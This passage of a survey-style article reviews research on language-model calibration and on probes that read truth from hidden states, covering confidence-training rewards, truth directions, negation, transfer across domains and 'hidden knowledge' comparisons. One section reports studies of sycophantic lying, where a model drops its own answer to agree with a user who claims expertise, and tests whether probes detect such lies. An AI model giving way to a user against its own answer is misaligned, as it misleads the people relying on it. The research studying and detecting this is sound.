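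The balance between the two terms also matters. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so giving up gives a higher reward on hard questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. When some of the paragraphs were removed, accuracy with this reward was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% with the right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematical problems and barely changed on another. Damani and colleagues' version kept accuracy close to that of the right-or-wrong reward in most of these tests.

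### Does the training hold on new tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs missing. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. On new questions of the same kind, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Most of the improvement came from the change in reward. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for the same written analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

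On six other question sets, the ECE was 0.40 for the untrained base model, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.21 after training with the new reward. The right-or-wrong reward therefore made calibration worse and the new reward improved it, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. Even with the new reward, the model sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks.

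Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a separate confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their reward also penalises a difference between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. They trained on mathematics and tested on other reasoning and factual questions:

| Model and reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
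|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Damani and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, right-or-wrong | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, Damani and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE on new tasks fell by more than half, but the AUROC was 0.54, so the model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. It had mainly learned to state lower confidence. Qwen3-8B learned more than that, but its confidence was still only modestly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

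RL-ARC's additional penalties also change which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is about 0.54, not 0.60. This incentive to be cautious may partly explain why RL-ARC does better on new tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

Instead of using rewards, Xi and colleagues replace the confidence stated in Qwen3-14B's sampled responses with the score of a probe on its hidden states, then train the base version of the model on the edited text. They trained the probe on trivia questions, and the final model can be used without access to hidden states. On three other sets of factual questions, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. These sets test recall of facts, as the training questions did, so the change in task is smaller than from mathematics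 to trivia.

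## Is the truth of a statement recorded as a direction inside the model?

P(True) and verbalized confidence both come from the model's output. A probe uses the hidden states instead, so it doesn't require prompting the model to judge the statement. In the simplest case, the model processes a statement it didn't write, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If the hidden states of true and false statements separate along some direction, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

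### From hidden states to a score

Finding and using a truth direction takes five steps:

1. Collect statements labelled true or false and give them to the model one at a time.
2. Store each statement's hidden state at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Average the hidden states of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻). The truth direction is the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
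4. For a new statement with hidden state x, subtract the average μ of all the training states and project the result onto θ, which gives z = θ · (x − μ).
5. Squash z to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two true statements have the states (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two false ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is θ = (2, 1), and the average of all four states is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (3, 1) has z = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A statement at (1, 2) has z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

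A score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean the statement has an 82% chance of being true. Doubling θ leaves every statement on the same side of the boundary but changes 0.82 to 0.95. Logistic regression, the usual alternative for the third step, adjusts θ until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. This also sets the length of θ, but that length is fitted only to statements like those in the training set.

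### The first probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and repeats the experiments, with almost the same results. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and each time the network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. With Llama 2-7B, its accuracy averaged 83% at layer 16 of 32 and 71% at the last layer. When prompted to judge the same statements, the model averaged at most 56%.

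Such a classifier needs labels, which is a problem when people can't tell which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two texts the scores p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

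L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, and the second is small when either score is near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 1, give a loss of 0.25 because of the second term. Swapping the two scores doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one.

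Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%. Choosing the answer the model considered more probable, after correcting for any overall preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, the method was also robust to misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

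The loss isn't defined in terms of truth, however. Suppose every question mentions its writer's guess. One text in each pair agrees with the guess and the other doesn't, so a direction for agreement with the writer could reach the same low loss as a direction for truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) made this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem by salience, which is how much the hidden states vary with a feature. Once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most salient feature left may be something other than the model's knowledge.

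### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a probe trained with labels on only affirmative statements, did not generalise to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a probe may detect whether the things a statement mentions are closely associated, rather than whether the statement is true. Paris and France are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false.

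The correlation between a statement's log-probability and its truth reverses in the same way. For LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. If the training set contains both kinds of statement, neither association nor probability reliably predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both kinds improved accuracy on negated statements about a different topic.

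Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the hidden states with two directions. Their approximation for a statement's hidden state is

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the other direction, t_P, true statements lie further than false ones if they are affirmative, but the order is reversed if they are negated. Bürger and colleagues fit both directions by least squares.

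Suppose μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). The difference of means is (2, 6) using affirmative statements alone and (2, 0) using both affirmative and negated statements.

| Statement | Hidden state | Projection, trained on affirmative only | Projection, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
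| Negated, false | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. If t_P were (0, 1), both negated statements would have a projection of zero, so the probe could not separate them.

In LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P misclassified almost all the negated ones. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a direction that distinguishes negated statements from affirmative ones. Its accuracy on new topics averaged 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of statements. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training set, their classifier was 75.1% accurate and logistic regression was 70.2% accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from including negated statements in the training set,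 and the classifier helped mainly with new sentence forms.

Bürger and colleagues took their hidden states from layer 12, and the choice of layer affects whether a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

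The relative strength of the two directions changes across layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that t_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the computation. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on affirmative statements but come from a layer where it classifies negated ones backwards.

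### How far one direction carries

If a model has a single direction for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

Shared wording could produce such results, but it doesn't seem to explain most of them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes classifiers that use only the words of the statements. One trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", was right on 50% of negated statements about Spanish words. The corresponding probes on hidden states were right on 96% with the 13B model and 99% with the 70B model.

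Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" was much worse. The wording classifier was always wrong, as expected if it had learned which pairs of numbers go with "true". The probe on the 13B model was right only 7% of the time, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe on the 70B model was right 55% of the time, which is about chance.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation for why a model trained to predict text would represent the truth of statements about cities and Spanish words along a common direction. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so evidence that a passage had been accurate so far helped to predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few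 training steps but learned to separate true from false along a direction only much later. Experiments on pretrained language models supported the same pattern.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes transfer between more distant kinds of truth. The statements were true by definition, by logic, as a matter of fact or within a work of fiction, or they were ethically right. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

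Ying and colleagues also tested sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and endorsed one option. They counted cases where the model switched to the user's option as "lies", and matched them with honest cases where the user endorsed the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.55. The results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every switch was to a wrong answer.

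The same probes failed on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. In this test a true statement counts as a lie, because the user expects a false one. The AUROC would be near 0 for a probe that tracked only literal truth, and near 1 for a probe that tracked only whether the speaker met the user's expectation. It was again about 0.55, so the probes did not cleanly measure either.

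Post-training seems to be part of why the probes fail on sycophancy. Probes trained on all the kinds of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, so its size may depend on the probe's training.

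A probe trained on all these domains together did well on each, about matching the best probe for that domain. Ying and colleagues infer that poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, since training on one domain may fail to find it. They think a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so for only one kind of truth, and others in between. But joint training could also succeed by adding separate features together. Suppose one feature separates true from false facts but stays constant in the sycophancy test, and a second separates the sycophancy cases but stays constant across the facts. Their sum would rank the cases correctly within each test. The joint probe was also trained on examples of sycophancy, so its success there is little evidence of how it would do on a new kind of deception.

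Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from the directions themselves. For probes with directions a and b, they computed

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test set. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, while the ordinary cosine of the angle between the directions explained 56%. The formula is equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Since the probe trained on the test domain was nearly perfect, it makes sense that any probe with similar scores also did well. Directions can also be almost perpendicular and still give similar scores, because hidden states barely vary in most of their dimensions.

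Transfer also fails within a single subject when statements take more work to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on two-city lists was almost perfect on such lists but had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, and most of the drop appeared by three cities. Training on five-city lists raised the AUROC on them only to 0.82. With two cities, the model can check both without counting. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which could account for some of the effect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they cannot rule out that the model was unable to judge some of these statements.

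Putting a question around the statement changes the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. The angle alone would be weak evidence of a meaningful change, but probes trained without the question were also much worse at ranking the hidden states produced with it at some layers. Training probes with the question sometimes helped. For example, probes trained on calculations with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts about cities without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

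### Plausible falsehoods and invented cities

Many early test sets contained false statements that were easy to spot, such as Azaria and Mitchell's "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues used the model's perplexity to make false statements that were harder to spot. For each true statement, they generated alternatives by swapping in other values, such as a different country for a city. They kept the true statement only if its perplexity was among the lowest 10% of all the versions, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. They then drew a false version from those with perplexity less than 10% above the true statement's, favouring the most plausible.

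On these statements, the accuracy of a classifier trained on Azaria and Mitchell's data fell from 83% to 74% at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. Training on the harder statements raised it to 77%. Accuracy barely changed for statements about cities, at 89%, but fell from 78% to 58% for those about animals, although that set had only 116 sentences. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so the classifier was using more than text probability. When Servedio and colleagues trained and tested classifiers of the same design on the model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was much lower, averaging 59%. Judging the model's own answers is a different problem from judging statements that it only reads.

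A two-way probe also has no category for statements the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these statements "neither" because no model could have learned whether they were true. The other statements were about real cities, medicines and words. The study covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

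Conformal prediction let the two-way probes abstain by giving each statement a set of possible labels instead of one. The method chooses the sets so that they contain the right label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. A statement counted as "neither" if its set contained both labels or none. Even so, the probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false.

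Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe learns three directions, which separate true, false and "neither" statements from everything else. It also considers every token instead of only the last one. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", no claim exists until "Latvia", so training searches for the signal only from that word onwards. If g_k is the score along direction k, the probability of label k is

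p_k = exp(α_k g_k + β_k) / Σⱼ exp(α_j g_j + β_j)

where α and β are fitted numbers. This probe was better than the two-way probes at sorting statements into the three classes, and it transferred better between subjects. But the "neither" statements all contain made-up words, so the third direction may detect unfamiliar names, not missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

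They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. The angle alone doesn't establish this asymmetry. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at the exact opposite point, (−1, 0), while "neither" statements lie at (0, 2). Subtracting the average of the other two groups gives a direction of (1.5, −1) for true statements and (−1.5, −1) for false ones. The cosine between these directions is −0.38 rather than −1, because both also point away from the "neither" group.

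### Is the direction the model's own?

An accurate probe shows that hidden states contain information that predicts truth, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output.

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt that ended with a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and called for the verdict "TRUE" or "FALSE". They replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a prompt about Toronto. Some of the states that moved the verdict towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, over its last word and full stop, so they trained their probes there. They then shifted these states along each probe's direction, by the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. If d is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect of the shift on false statements is

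(d for false statements after the shift − d for false statements before) / (d for true statements − d for false statements before)

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true statements true. A matching formula covers shifts from true to false. All the test statements were about Spanish words, which none of these probes were trained on.

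| Probe and training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Consistency search, same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

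The first three probes classified the test statements about equally well, but their effects on the 13B model differed greatly. To see how this can happen, suppose truth adds (1, 0) to a hidden state and falsehood subtracts it, while an unrelated feature adds or subtracts (2, 2). The true statements lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves the state. Logistic regression approaches a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated feature and separates the true statements from the false ones. This direction classifies the statements better than the difference of means, but shifting a state along it doesn't reproduce the change from false to true.

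The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about such tests. Marks and Tegmark trained that probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. The probe classified truth poorly overall, but shifting states along its direction had a large effect. This may be because truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. Testing on the negated versions, where the correlation was −0.89, would better distinguish truth from text probability.

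Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the hidden state of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and compared the change in log-probability for the right ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. They added this control to remove any effect that the shift has on all endings alike. The remaining effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their own "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' classifier and 0.16 for the difference of means, the method that did best in Marks and Tegmark's test.

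Ying and colleagues' shared direction also failed to improve answers. They shifted Llama-8B's internal states along each direction on factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the shared direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the shared direction may be a combination of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the output. If so, the shared direction could still help detect falsehoods, but it wouldn't be a record of truth that the model uses to answer questions.

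A direction that represented the model's own verdict would also have to match that verdict when it is wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the training labels come from people, who may know facts the model hasn't learned. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its verdict on that statement is "true", but training a probe on correct labels pushes the probe's score towards "false". If the probe were highly accurate on statements the model gets wrong, that would be evidence that it measures something other than the model's verdict.

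Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by using simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very probably understood. But among such statements, the true ones are also the ones people commonly believe, and they acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Popular misconceptions would reveal the difference, because a direction for common belief would give them high scores.

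## Do hidden states know more than the model's output shows?

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's own answers are right. If such a probe separates right from wrong answers better than any score computed from the model's output, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the output doesn't show, which researchers call hidden knowledge. This is possible in principle because computing token probabilities from a hidden state can discard information. Whether an experiment finds hidden knowledge depends heavily on which output score the probe is compared with.

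### The token that carries the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes at different tokens in free-form answers from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whether the answer is right depends only on "Hartford". They call such tokens the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them. A probe predicted correctness fairly well right after the question, before the model began to answer. Its AUROC then fell as the answer went on, but rose to its peak at the exact answer tokens.

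The table gives AUROC for the instruction-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
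| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer was always best, but its lead over the lowest token score ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. For Llama on trivia, most of what the probe could detect was already in the token probabilities.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question. In one of these kinds, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right answer at least once. Choosing the most common answer always fails on those questions, so a large gain over that method is less impressive than it sounds.

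Other probes were used to predict the pattern of the 30 answers. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for detecting questions where the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Sampling methods have the same weakness.

### Knowledge as a ranking of candidate answers

A probe that detects wrong answers may only detect uncertainty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a score ranks different answers to the same question:

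K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K is the AUROC within one question, except that ties count as failures. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states has a higher average K than every score computed from its token probabilities.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

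| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its score for the correct answer "Volvo" is only 0.080. Perfect knowledge in this sense therefore doesn't require scores that can be read as the probability that an answer is true.

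The main experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on questions about other people and things, so that it couldn't learn the test facts from its training labels. The probe had a higher K than sequence probability, its length-normalised version and P(True) for all three models and all four kinds of question.

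The average gap was 40% relative to the best of the three output scores, which is the difference between a K of 0.50 and 0.70, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama, and 12.5% in a smaller test on Qwen3-32B. P(True) was the best output score every time, so the size of the gap depends mainly on how well each model judges a proposed answer.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This limits the probe's practical value, because it can only choose among answers the model has sampled. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.0% for choosing the most common answer. Choosing by probe score would have given 32.0% if the right answer had always been among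 the candidates.

### Where the signal comes from

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's prediction about an answer depends on the question. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones in a model. They blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the cases where it changed "question-anchored" and the others "answer-anchored".

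This definition guarantees some difference between the two groups, but a second test also supported the distinction. When Luo and colleagues gave the model only its answer, without the question, the probe's scores changed a lot in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. The model was also right more often in question-anchored cases, which tended to involve better-known people and things. For obscure facts, the probe relied more on the answer text. In those cases, the probe may detect that an answer looks like the ones the model gets wrong, without any information about the fact in question.

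Treating the two cases separately improved detection. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.776, and a pair of specialised probes had 0.812. Adjusting how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question raised the AUROC to 0.831. Using the lowest token score to detect errors gave 0.709, and P(True) gave 0.499. But Llama-3-8B is a base model, and Kadavath and colleagues found that base models need examples in the prompt for P(True) to work well.

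Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside the model. They took questions on which the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden states of middle layers into token scores the same way the model converts its final layer. The right token counted as readable if it scored higher there than up to eight wrong answers of the same type. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it was readable on 23% to 42% of these questions.

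A trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. But the logit lens, this probe and a third method all agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the estimated amount of hidden knowledge depends on the method used.

Even when the right answer could be read from the hidden state, the model wasn't close to outputting it. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state to give the right token the support it typically had in successful answers. This made it the top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures, but when the right token trailed by a similar margin, failures with a readable answer were harder to repair than those without one. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct after the edit, since the rest of an answer can be wrong even if its first token is right. The edit also requires knowing the right answer,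 so it can't be used to correct a model in practice.

Changing a prompt's wording can be enough to get the right answer from a model. For some facts, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that succeeded and another that failed. Copying a late hidden state from the successful run into the failed one produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a run about a different fact.

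*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in larger models without using hidden states. It took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted a fact as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model should be able to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

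GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passage may also provide clues. Still, Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may elicit a fact that seems available only to a probe.

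### A misplaced threshold

A wrong threshold for saying yes can also keep a model's answers from showing what it has computed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from valid ones by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

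They then looked at the margin, which is the raw score of YES minus the raw score of NO. A model restricted to these two tokens outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model outputs YES for all four, even though the valid conclusions have higher margins and a threshold of 3.5 would classify all four correctly.

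Something similar happened in Qwen3-0.6B. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

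| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 4B model's threshold was already in the right place. The 8B model did worse for another reason. 113 of its written replies contained neither YES nor NO. In both of these larger models, the probe beat the margin by only about 0.01.

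Putting four solved examples in the prompt had much the same effect as fitting the threshold. The examples moved the average margin of Qwen3-0.6B from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed. Examples had a similar effect on P(True) in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. The base version of the 0.6B model also had a misplaced threshold, so post-training didn't create the problem.

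Changing the threshold would not fix some failures. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. In another test, the 0.6B model had to judge where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe had an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin only 0.587, so a larger part of the signal was missing from the output.

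The probe's high score on the logic task also overstates how well the model followed the logic. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, apparently because many altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. For conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This gap is better evidence that the model used the premises.

A misplaced threshold explains why a model's yes-or-no answers can be much worse than its probe's, but it doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. Their result needs to be tested against output scores that rank answers better.

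### Stronger output scores

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on multiple-choice questions, using 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. The researchers used 50 labelled questions to compute a direction, the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. They compared this direction with two kinds of output score. Cloze scoring uses the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question. Lettered scoring lists the options together and uses the probabilities of their letters.

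On three tests of knowledge, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test. It fell short of the best lettered score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. With 200 labelled questions, the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points, and a logistic regression probe did no better than the direction. Since the output is computed from the hidden states, these results show that a simple probe can miss information that the model's output layer extracts.

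The same direction can therefore look like evidence for or against hidden knowledge, depending on the output score. Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with token scores and P(True), and Gekhman and colleagues compared theirs with sequence probability and P(True), all of which score one answer at a time. Clustered self-assessment, which lists the model's own alternatives as options, ranked answers better than P(True). Gekhman and colleagues did not include a baseline of this kind, and the 40% gap might shrink against one. Their probe also benefited from training on labelled answers, which P(True) did not have.

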